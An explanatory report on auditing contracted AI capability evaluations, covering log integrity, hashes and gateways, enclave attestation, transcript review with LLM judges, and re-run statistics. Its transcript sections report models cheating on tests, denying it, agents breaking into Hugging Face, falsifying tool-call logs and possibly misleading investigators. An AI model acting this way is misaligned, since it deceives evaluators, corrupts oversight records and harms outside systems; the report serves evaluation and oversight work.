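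An institute can also use the log to repeat the evaluation when the recorded answers aren't enough. The command `inspect log export-config` extracts the task, model, generation settings, solver and other options into a file that Inspect can use to start a new evaluation. The institute still needs the same versions of the contractor's code, data and sandbox images.

### Edited scores and omitted runs

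Everything so far depends on the log being genuine. Inspect helps an honest team keep track of its own corrections. When someone changes a score with its editing function, Inspect keeps the old value, records who made the change and why, and adds an entry to the item's events.

The edit history offers much less protection against a dishonest contractor. Whoever makes an edit can enter any name as its author, and the history is stored in the same file as the scores. Inspect lets users load a log, change any part of it and save it again. A contractor could therefore change an answer, delete the history or invent a whole run, and the file would still open normally.

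Omitted runs are a harder problem because the delivered files may contain no sign of them. In one version of the example, the contractor started with 220 tasks and dropped 20 that crashed. If those 20 count as failures, the score is 120 out of 220, or 55%. A contractor could also run the whole evaluation five times and deliver only the best log. With 200 tasks and a true score of 60%, this would raise the reported score by up to about four percentage points on average. Choosing the best of several scaffolds after seeing the results could raise it further.

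Routine clean-up can have the same effect. One of Inspect's clean-up options deletes logs from interrupted attempts. Users can also mark runs as invalid, and Inspect will repeat them automatically when it next processes that set of evaluations. Repeating a run is sensible if a sandbox broke, but if the contractor marks runs as invalid because the model refused to cooperate, the repeats will bias the score. The contract should require contractors to keep the original logs and explain each invalid run.

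Counting items can reveal careless omissions. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a framework for evaluations marked by language models, in which each run records its number of input items. If the number of marked answers differs, the run was interrupted or filtered. An institute can compare an Inspect log with the contractor's dataset in the same way, but this will not reveal an entire evaluation that the contractor left out.

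### Evidence from outside the contractor's files

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates the integrity of a record from its completeness. Signatures and similar protections can show that nobody has altered a log's entries, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody wrote down. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that an auditor cannot support a claim of completeness without a second record that someone else keeps. Zhao's cases concern companies that use AI agents, but the same reasoning applies to a contractor's logs.

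An institute has four main remedies, and each establishes something different.

| Remedy | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Storage that the institute controls | Which files arrived, when, and in what versions | False contents, and evaluations logged elsewhere |
| File hashes fixed when the run ends | That a file has not changed since then | Changes made before that moment |
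| A list of all planned runs | Whether each planned run has a log or an explanation | Runs that the contractor never declared |
| Usage records from the developer or a gateway | Whether the logs account for all the model calls on that route | Calls made through another account or on private hardware |

The institute can control log storage fairly easily. Inspect can write logs directly to a cloud service such as Amazon S3, so the institute can provide the destination and set it to keep every version of each file. The choice of service matters because some let users overwrite files, as Inspect's documentation warns about Hugging Face's storage buckets.

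A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the contractor sends the institute a log's hash as soon as a run ends, the institute can later confirm that it has received the same file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes logs in which each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash, so a later change or deletion shows up at a particular point. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash in it, so an outside party has to hold at least one of them, as Zhao also recommends.

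*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a strict logging system that follows a plan the researchers fix in advance and stores hashes of every request and response. An interrupted run can resume only if its log so far matches the start of the plan. When a run ends, the software records a hash of every file and locks the folder. The records from the study's two campaigns had no visible engineering defect, but both campaigns failed the reliability threshold that the researchers had set beforehand, so an authentic log doesn't guarantee that the measurement is stable enough to use.

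A list of planned runs gives the institute something definite to compare with the logs. Zhao argues that before anyone looks at the evidence, people should specify the exact claim, its scope, which records would settle it and who writes those records. "We delivered all the logs" is too vague. A better claim would be that every call to the tested model under this contract between 1 and 14 March appears in a delivered log, which could be checked against the gateway's records.

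A gateway is a server that passes requests to the developer and records each one. If the contractor has to use the institute's gateway, or an account the institute opened for the contract, reviewers can match the gateway or account records with the logs in both directions. Suppose the 200 runs account for 40 million tokens but the gateway recorded 95 million. The other 55 million may come from debugging, in which case the contractor should have labelled logs of it. They may also come from a complete evaluation that the contractor didn't deliver.

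One genuine call that matches no log contradicts the claim that the logs are complete, but supporting that claim requires the gateway to have captured every call. A contractor could bypass the gateway by using a second account, although this would take deliberate deception. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there may be no outside record. Records from the institute's own gateway are better evidence than the developer's, because the developer has an interest in the result.

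For models that contractors access over the internet, a gateway and institute-controlled storage together deal with most of the risk at little cost. The Connect layer in UK AISI's Engineering Playbook could serve as the gateway, although UK AISI hasn't said whether contractors must use it.

### Evaluations inside secure hardware

Researchers are working on a stronger form of proof. Some processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the software that started there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which an outsider makes three checks on this statement. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the software's hash must match an approved version, and the statement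 must include a fresh number that the outsider supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applied this to benchmarks. The developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the evaluator loads encrypted test code and questions, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, code and data. In a trial on Amazon's enclaves, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, none of which involved an agent. Each token cost about 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The compressed model scored 51% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed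 model.

Newer hardware has removed most of that slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of about 1.5% to 3% when running a model with 229 billion parameters on four and eight protected GPUs. Badly configured software could still cause a slowdown of 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may give them a commercial interest in the technology. They measured speed on a single machine and did not test whether the protection holds.

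That protection may fail against a contractor with physical access to the hardware. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards enclaves that give up resistance to physical attack to gain speed. An enclave in the contractor's own server room would therefore provide weaker evidence than one in a data centre run by a third party. In either case, the institute has to trust the enclave's manufacturer.

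Attestation could also help when the model offered under a given name changes. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that a server with open-source code compute a hash of the secret model it has loaded and include that hash in the signed statement. Anyone using the service could then check that it was running the model that earned a given benchmark score.

None of this is ready to replace logs. The design by Schnabl and colleagues releases only one overall score, so the institute would have proof that the model scored 60% but no transcripts to search for an exposed secret string. A signed statement about one run also doesn't rule out other runs. Agent evaluations would be harder to protect because they involve sandboxes, tools and sometimes internet access. Purely mathematical proofs that a model produced an answer don't need trusted hardware, but Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders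 of magnitude slower. An institute could reasonably try attestation now on a fixed set of questions, especially where the developer and contractor won't share their secrets, but requiring it for the 200 cyber tasks would be premature.

### Opening logs from outside

A log also comes from another organisation and contains text written by a model that may have been trying to break into computers. The October 2026 releases of Inspect stopped it from loading code files or setting up models named in a log. Users can turn some of this behaviour back on with the `trust_log` setting, which lets Inspect run the log's task file when it recalculates results. Reviewers should leave it off unless they have already read the code.

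Viewing a log carries a smaller risk because its text can include links, images and formatting. Since 1 October, Inspect's viewer has had an option to show everything as plain text. An institute can reduce both risks by updating Inspect before it opens contractors' files and opening them on a machine that holds no passwords or other sensitive data. If it needs the contractor's older version of Inspect to reproduce a result, it should run that version only on an isolated machine.

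### Who may see the logs

A full log of a biological or cyber evaluation is sensitive because it contains the questions, the correct answers and any dangerous information the model produced. The institute, the contractor and the developer have different reasons to share or withhold it.

The institute has the simplest case for access to the logs, since it will rely on the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that logs should be released by default, with suitable limits on access, because otherwise people have to trust benchmark results without evidence. To address objections, they propose anonymizing transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

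A contractor may want to keep a log private because anyone with all 200 items and their answers could reuse the test without paying for it. If the items leaked into training data, the test would lose its value to the institute too. Developers may also want to keep logs private, because the transcripts may reveal ways around a model's safeguards, or details of a model that the company hasn't released.

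*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but would keep back dangerous test data, methods of defeating safeguards, and questions that could leak into training data. The public might receive a general description, while governments and other trusted bodies could see more under suitable controls. On this view, the arguments against publishing a log do not justify withholding it from the institute that paid for the work. ISED is part of a government that would benefit from such access, but its distinction between audiences is sound because an institute can keep a log secret.

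Deciding how much of the logs a developer should see is harder. ISED suggests developers may need detailed findings to fix weaknesses in their models. But full logs would give a developer the test questions, which it could then train on, even by accident. An institute could share the transcripts that reveal a weakness and keep the other test questions private.

Redaction, or removing sensitive parts before sharing, can defeat the purpose of a review, because reviewers need the secret strings to re-score the answers and the commands to see how the model got them. A redacted file also won't match the hash of the original. If the contractor insists on redaction, the institute can require it to keep the original, provide hashes of both versions, and let cleared staff compare a random selection of originals and redacted copies on the contractor's premises.

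Software may eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI when the parties cannot share their data, models or tests (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing it or receiving a copy. An institute might use something similar to re-score the contractor's 200 answers and learn only that 130 were correct, but someone would still have to read the transcripts to find the 14 runs with an exposed string.

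## Reading transcripts: does the score mean what it says?

A log can be complete and genuine and still contain a misleading score. In the hypothetical cyber test, the log accurately records the 14 runs in which the model found the secret string in an exposed file, and the scorer correctly matched the strings. Only someone who reads the transcripts would notice that these successes involved no break-in.

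### Five ways a score can mislead

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What a reader would see in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Too high | The model passes without doing what the task was supposed to require |
| Leaked answer | Too high | The answer appears in a prompt, file or web page before the model has worked it out |
| Broken tool or environment | Too low | The same error keeps returning, or a program is missing |
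| Refusal | Too low | The model declines the task, or stops trying partway through |
| Faulty grading | Either | A correct answer fails, or a wrong one passes |

An institute may need to claim that a new model has some ability or that it lacks one, so its reviewers have to read failed runs as well as successful ones. Such claims are weaker when the model succeeded through shortcuts or leaked answers, or failed because of broken tools or refusals.

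### How common these problems are

Refusals can account for a large share of failures. In 2025, UK AISI published an analysis of 6,390 transcripts from its private cyber tests, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Staff read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, then measured features of the whole set, such as transcript length and how often the model called each tool. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The scorer had counted all these runs as ordinary failures. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. Other models started work and then gave up, for example by asking the user for more information.

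Faults in the tools and scaffold are also common. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, so the obstacles may have caused fewer than 40% of the failures.

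The same project found a leak in τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on airline customer service. A scaffold in the benchmark's official repository gave worked examples to the model, and some of them were test items. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the scaffold's results.

Kirgis and colleagues later found faults in 25 of that benchmark's 50 tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The score is the chance that a model succeeds at a task five times out of five. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

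Those two averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the tasks removed, so half of the benchmark was almost impossible to pass, whatever the model's ability. But the researchers started from tasks that nearly every model failed, and their rubric excluded any run that the benchmark had marked as a success. They were therefore much more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. A reviewer who used only this rubric on the hypothetical cyber test would miss all 14 runs with the exposed string.

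Grading errors can be large even in well-known tests. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's task set, that underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the scorer accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

Evaluators often use the word "cheating" for shortcuts and for looking up leaked answers. CAISI defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. CAISI searched its old transcripts with an LLM judge, and people then confirmed each successful case. NIST reports these shares of logs in which cheating produced a success:

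| Benchmark | What it tests | Successes due to cheating, as a share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cyber challenges | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 0.1% from leaked solutions, 0.2% from exploiting the grader |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Exploiting known software weaknesses | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the judge may have missed cases. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and CAISI found that several models had exploited loopholes in the same few tasks. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

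UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it analysed attempted to cheat in some cyber runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. This rate counts attempts, most of which may fail, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's. UK AISI also says its staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results.

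Asking the model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for reading the transcript. In UK AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

When a model cheats often, its score can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's June 2026 evaluation gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers the higher figure beyond the range its test can measure reliably. An institute that received either figure without the scoring rule would badly misjudge the model.

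### From a question to a rubric

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed procedure. Staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR helped write it, and CAISI reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons from its own transcript reviews. Both papers address evaluators in general. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has published an account of reading a contractor's transcripts with this procedure, but it is easy to apply to the hypothetical cyber test.

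The reviewer first chooses a question specific enough to answer from transcripts, such as "In how many successful runs did the model get the string without exploiting the intended weakness?" "Did the test work?" is too broad. The choice of question also affects how much proof the reviewer needs. A few confirmed cases are enough to establish that a model ever did something dangerous, and the main risk is missing them. If the reviewer wants to correct a score, false alarms matter as much as missed cases.

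Next, the reviewer checks that the record contains enough to answer the question. For the exposed string, it must include the full instructions, every command and its output, the score, and a description of the intended solution. Contractors may not think to supply that description. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its LLM judges became much more reliable at spotting unintended solutions once they had the intended ones. An institute should therefore require contractors to deliver a written, machine-readable solution for each item.

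The reviewer then reads some transcripts without any automated help. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling both passes and failures, along with runs that are likely to reveal faults:

- successes that took suspiciously few steps;
- failures that ended close to a time or token limit;
- runs with tool errors;
- cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

Keyword searches can help, but they miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find refusals. They found a few but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.

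What the reviewer learns from this reading goes into a rubric, which is a written procedure for labelling transcripts. A rubric for the exposed string could have four steps:

1. If the run failed, stop and label it "not relevant".
2. Find the first message in which the secret string appears.
3. Check whether the model had exploited the intended weakness, or another weakness that the task's rules allow, before that message.
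4. If it had not, label the run "unintended success" and cite the message.

A person could apply this rubric to all 120 successful runs, but long transcripts make that slow. Many transcripts in UK AISI's study exceeded 10,000 words. An LLM judge can read the transcripts first and pass suspicious ones to a person.

Reviewers can do much of this work with two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent. Inspect Scout is open-source software that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. It lets reviewers filter transcripts, search for phrases, apply an LLM judge and compare the judge's labels with their own. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to find transcripts that match a plain-language description, and helps users refine their rubrics. If an institute requires contractors to use Inspect, the logs it receives will already be in a format Scout can read.

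Small choices in setting up the judge can affect its accuracy. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the judge to give an explanation before the label and to cite the relevant message, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also recommend splitting long transcripts. Judges can favour text from their own or similar models, so an institute could use a judge from a different developer. CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive judges, which produced false alarms but were less likely to miss a whole type of cheating, and then narrowed the rubric. It also combined labels from several models and looked closely at cases where the labels differed.

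### How many transcripts a person must read

Two measures describe how well a judge performs. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really have the problem. Recall is the share of affected transcripts that the judge flags.

Suppose a judge reads the 120 successful runs and flags 20. A reviewer reads those 20 and finds that 12 used the exposed string, so the judge's precision is 60%. There are 14 such runs in total, so its recall is 12 out of 14, or about 86%. The reviewer can correct the score to 108 out of 200, or 54%, which is close to the true 53%.

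In practice, the reviewer wouldn't know that the total was 14. To estimate how many cases the judge missed, the reviewer also has to read transcripts that it didn't flag. If the reviewer reads a random 30 of the remaining 100, there is a 49% chance that the sample will include neither of the two missed cases. Finding none would rule out nine or more missed cases with about 95% confidence, but not eight. The reviewer would have read 50 transcripts instead of 120, and could report that the corrected score was probably between 50% and 54%.

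The saving is greater when a problem is rare. At the 0.3% rate of successful cheating that CAISI found on Cybench, three in 1,000 transcripts would contain it. If a judge catches all three but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, a person has to read about 53 transcripts, of which 6% are genuine cases. Without a judge, the person would have to read about 630 transcripts at random for a 95% chance of finding even one case. For this reason, CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating.

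Published results show that accuracy depends heavily on the question. Dubois and colleagues tested a judge for refusals on 400 samples and report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1. Refusals are relatively easy to recognise. Deciding whether a τ-Bench task was faulty proved harder:

| Who checked the 50 tasks | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
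| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Researchers at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% | 0.82 |

Kirgis and colleagues calculated these figures by treating their own manual labels as correct. The two models missed few faulty tasks but wrongly flagged many sound ones, so they were useful for choosing what people should read but not for deleting tasks automatically. The Amazon researchers, who had separately checked the same benchmark by hand, disagreed with Kirgis and colleagues about nine of the 50 tasks. An institute should therefore have at least two people independently label each transcript on difficult questions, and should report how often they agree.

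People should label the transcripts without seeing the judge's answers, and the set should include both flagged and unflagged ones. Kapoor and colleagues checked only a sample of the transcripts their judge had flagged, so they could estimate its precision but not its recall. If reviewers revise the rubric after seeing the judge's mistakes, they should test it on new transcripts, because a rubric will usually do better on the examples that shaped it. They should also repeat the test if they switch judge models. Dubois and colleagues list how many transcripts to label as an open question.

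### What the findings do to the score

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to first count how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs. If a model attempted a shortcut in 30 runs and failed all of them, the attempts may be a safety concern, but they did not inflate the score.

The institute has to choose how to count the 14 runs that succeeded by using the exposed string. Counting them as failures gives 53%, while leaving them out gives 106 out of 186, or 57%. Neither figure is quite right, because the model might have solved some of these tasks properly if the file had not been there. The best remedy is to remove the file and run the 14 tasks again. Until then, the institute should report both figures and the rule behind each.

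An institute can report that the model solved 106 tasks as intended and found an unplanned route in another 14, without settling whether those 14 should count. Security experts can then judge whether that route would exist in a real network. Some people think a success should count however the model achieved it. This argument has some force in cyber tests, since real attackers also look for passwords that someone has left exposed. Kirgis and colleagues reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, and that a success which depends on an accident of the test may not recur.

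Problems that lower scores need more careful statistics. Suppose tools malfunctioned in 50 of the 200 runs, and the model passed 15 of those 50 (30%) and 105 of the other 150 (70%). The risk ratio, the first success rate divided by the second, is 0.43. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, because harder tasks may need more tool calls and so produce more malfunctions. Working tools therefore might not have raised the first rate to 70%. To measure the effect of the malfunctions, the institute would have to fix the tools and repeat the affected runs. The same applies to refusals, where an elicitation review would examine what the model could have done.

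### When outsiders read a developer's records

METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI shows how difficult transcript review becomes on a very large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

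OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

The choice of records made a large difference. At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the return visits led it to revise its report significantly. For example, until the third visit, the investigators had mistaken one agent's name for a phase of a project. An institute that lets a contractor choose which transcripts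 to deliver could be misled in the same way, even if the contractor is honest.

The investigators tested whether the final set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An institute could check a random sample of its gateway records against a contractor's transcripts in the same way.

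The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls in which the command shown was not the command that ran. Every case they found was small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out tampering that left no trace. A log can therefore be wrong even if the contractor hasn't altered it, because the model under test may have interfered with the logging. Keeping the logging software where the model can't access it reduces this risk.

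Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, which added another uncertainty. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and so to describe deceptive acts too charitably. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model deliberately misled the investigators.

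Several questions were outside the agreed scope, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An institute reviewing a contractor is in a stronger position because it pays for the work and can set the terms of access in advance.

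The incident also suggests that evaluators should look for faulty items early. According to METR, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. UK AISI's most striking case of attempted cheating also occurred on a task that its staff had made impossible by misconfiguring it. Several cheating attempts on the same item are therefore a good reason to check whether it can be solved.

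### Are LLM judges worth the money?

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that if an evaluation needs an LLM judge to check it because its scorer is unreliable, the judge will need checking too, and so on without end. Judges also cost money, which an evaluator could spend on more runs or tasks.

They reply that finding a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts competently. The judge also has to read each transcript only a few times, while an agent rereads its growing history at every step. They conclude that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs, but they give no measured costs for this comparison. Some of them work for Transluce and Meridian Labs, which develop Docent and Inspect Scout.

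The first part of the reply is right for narrow questions, and the near-perfect results on refusals support it. It is doubtful for broad questions, where the judge has to decide what matters or interpret motives, given the many false alarms on τ-Bench and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol. Human labels do stop the regress, because they let people measure the judge's errors directly, but only to the extent that the labelers agree with each other. An institute with no time to label transcripts should use the judge's output to choose which ones to read, and report only the cases that a person has confirmed.

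The available cost figures vary widely. UK AISI paid about £30 to scan 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, or roughly 33p each. At that price, asking one question about all 200 runs of the cyber test would cost about £67. METR's investigation used roughly $300 of model access per transcript, but that included experiments and many different questions. The cost of a routine review of a contractor's work should be much closer to UK AISI's figure than to METR's.

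More runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they can't correct a systematic error such as the exposed file, so it makes sense to read a small batch of transcripts before paying for the full set of runs. Kapoor and colleagues would have saved the cost of their τ-Bench runs with the leaking scaffold if they had found the leaked examples in the first few transcripts.

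## Spot re-runs: how much to repeat and when two results agree

Transcripts can show whether a success was genuine, but not whether the model would succeed again. In the hypothetical cyber test, the contractor ran each of the 200 tasks once, and a model that solved a task might fail it on the next attempt. To find out whether the model would score 60% again, the institute has to run it again. Repeating all 200 tasks can take a lot of time and money, so the institute may repeat only some of them in a spot re-run. It then has to decide how many tasks to repeat, which ones, and how big a difference from the contractor's scores would suggest an error.

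### Repeating, rebuilding or replacing the test

An institute can run the contractor's code again, write new code for the same items, or measure the same ability with different items.

| Check | What stays the same | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the contractor's code | Items, scaffold, scorer and settings | A lucky score, an unreported setting, a different model version, selective reporting | Faults in the code, items or scorer, which affect both results |
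| Reproduce with independently written code | Items and the written description of the test | Bugs in the contractor's code, steps missing from the description | Wrong answer keys, ambiguous tasks, a flawed marking guide |
| Test the ability another way | Only the ability | Leaked items, tasks that reward a narrow skill | Faults that both tests happen to share |

Repeating the hypothetical test with the contractor's code would not reveal the exposed strings. If the institute rebuilt the simulated networks from a written description, it probably wouldn't make the same mistake. The model's score on those tasks might then fall, which would lead someone to look for the reason.

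An institute that has received a working Inspect evaluation should repeat it before paying for new code or a different test, because a difference in results is easiest to explain when little has changed between runs.

### Why identical settings give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random, which is called sampling. Two runs can therefore diverge early and stay different, especially when the model acts as an agent and its first few commands determine what it sees next. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token.

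Even then, the answers can differ because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and then 101. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. So the model's probabilities can shift very slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text changes with it.

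Hosting can cause larger differences. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on a joint test in November 2024, lists the cloud host, hardware, model version and quantization among the choices that may affect results. Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, and two companies that host the same open-weight model may quantize it differently. The developer may also have changed the model offered under the same name, as DeepSeek did.

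Agent tests have further sources of variation, such as slow websites and tools that time out. Some tests also use a second language model to play the human user. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe a run in which the simulated user invented a flight reservation, with a confirmation number, and the agent relied on it in later steps.

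Extra runs tend to average out the effects of sampling and batching, but not a shift caused by a different host or model version.

### How far two scores can differ by chance

Suppose the institute picks 40 of the 200 tasks and runs each once. It should compare its score with the contractor's score on the same 40 tasks, not with the overall 60%, because those 40 may be easier or harder than the rest.

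Let p be the probability that the model solves a particular item in one run. The result of a run is either 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1−p). The contractor's run and the institute's run both vary, so the variance of the difference between them is 2p(1−p). For n items, each with its own p, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

standard error = √(sum of 2p(1−p) over all items) ÷ n

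If p is 0.5 for all 40 items, each item contributes 0.5 and the sum is 20. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, and dividing by 40 gives a standard error of 0.112, or 11.2 percentage points. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about ±22 points. If the contractor scored 60% on these tasks, a re-run score anywhere from 38% to 82% would not be good evidence of an error.

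Running each item several times narrows the band. If both sides run each item five times, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √5 and the band becomes about ±10 points.

| Items repeated | Runs per item on each side | Total runs by the institute | 95% band if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | ±22 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | ±5 points |

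The contractor has to make the extra runs too. If it ran each task only once, five runs per task by the institute would give a band of ±17 points for the 40 tasks, and more runs by the institute could not bring it below about ±15. If an institute wants precise comparisons, its contract should therefore require several runs per task. If the contractor has already delivered single runs, the institute will learn more by running all 200 tasks once than by running 40 of them five times.

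These bands are worst cases, because p(1−p) is largest when p is 0.5. An item that the model always solves or never solves adds nothing to the sum. The International Network's third joint exercise gives some idea of how many items fall in between. Two models each made ten attempts at 79 tasks from Intercode, a cyber benchmark. One model both passed and failed on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). If half of the institute's 40 tasks had a p of 0.5 and the model always solved or always failed the others, the band for single runs would be about ±15 points instead of ±22.

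When each side has made one run per item and nothing else differs, reviewers can estimate the sum in the formula by counting the items on which the two sides disagree, so they don't have to guess each p. Suppose the contractor's runs solved 24 of the 40 tasks and the institute's solved 20. They disagree on ten tasks, seven solved only by the contractor's runs and three only by the institute's. The standard error is √10 ÷ 40, or 7.9 points, so the band is about ±15 and the ten-point gap could easily be chance. If the contractor's runs had instead solved ten tasks that the institute's failed, and the institute's had solved only one that the contractor's failed, the gap would be 22.5 points, which is outside the band of ±16, and the institute should look for a cause.

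Reviewers should also compare results on individual tasks. If a model passes a task in all five of the contractor's runs and fails it in all five of the institute's, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever the model's true pass rate on that task. A single result like this can reveal a missing file or a changed setting even when the overall scores are close.

### When two results agree

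A gap inside the band does not show that two results agree. With a band of ±22 points, two scores could match exactly even if the model's average over many runs were 20 points lower on the institute's machines. The institute should decide how large a gap would change its conclusions, then do enough runs to rule out a gap of that size.

Suppose a ten-point gap would matter. If the two scores differ by two points and the band is ±5, the true gap probably lies between −3 and +7 points, and the institute can say the results agree. If the band is ±10, the true gap could be from −8 to +12 points, so the comparison is undecided. The institute should then either make more runs or say that it made too few to tell, rather than report a successful repeat.

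Publishing the band alongside the two scores would follow NIST's advice to report uncertainty. For more complicated cases, UK AISI released a statistical tool called HiBayES in May 2025. The institute's *Science of Evaluations* page describes it as a framework that accounts for the hierarchical structure of advanced evaluations. Here, runs belong to items and items belong to benchmarks. A hierarchical model estimates all these levels together, so the estimate for an item with only a few runs also uses some information from similar items.

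The simple formula is enough for a single comparison of independent runs. Its band is too narrow when runs tend to fail together, for example when 20 tasks share a simulated network that crashes. A hierarchical model can account for this if the analyst specifies which tasks belong together.

### Which items to repeat

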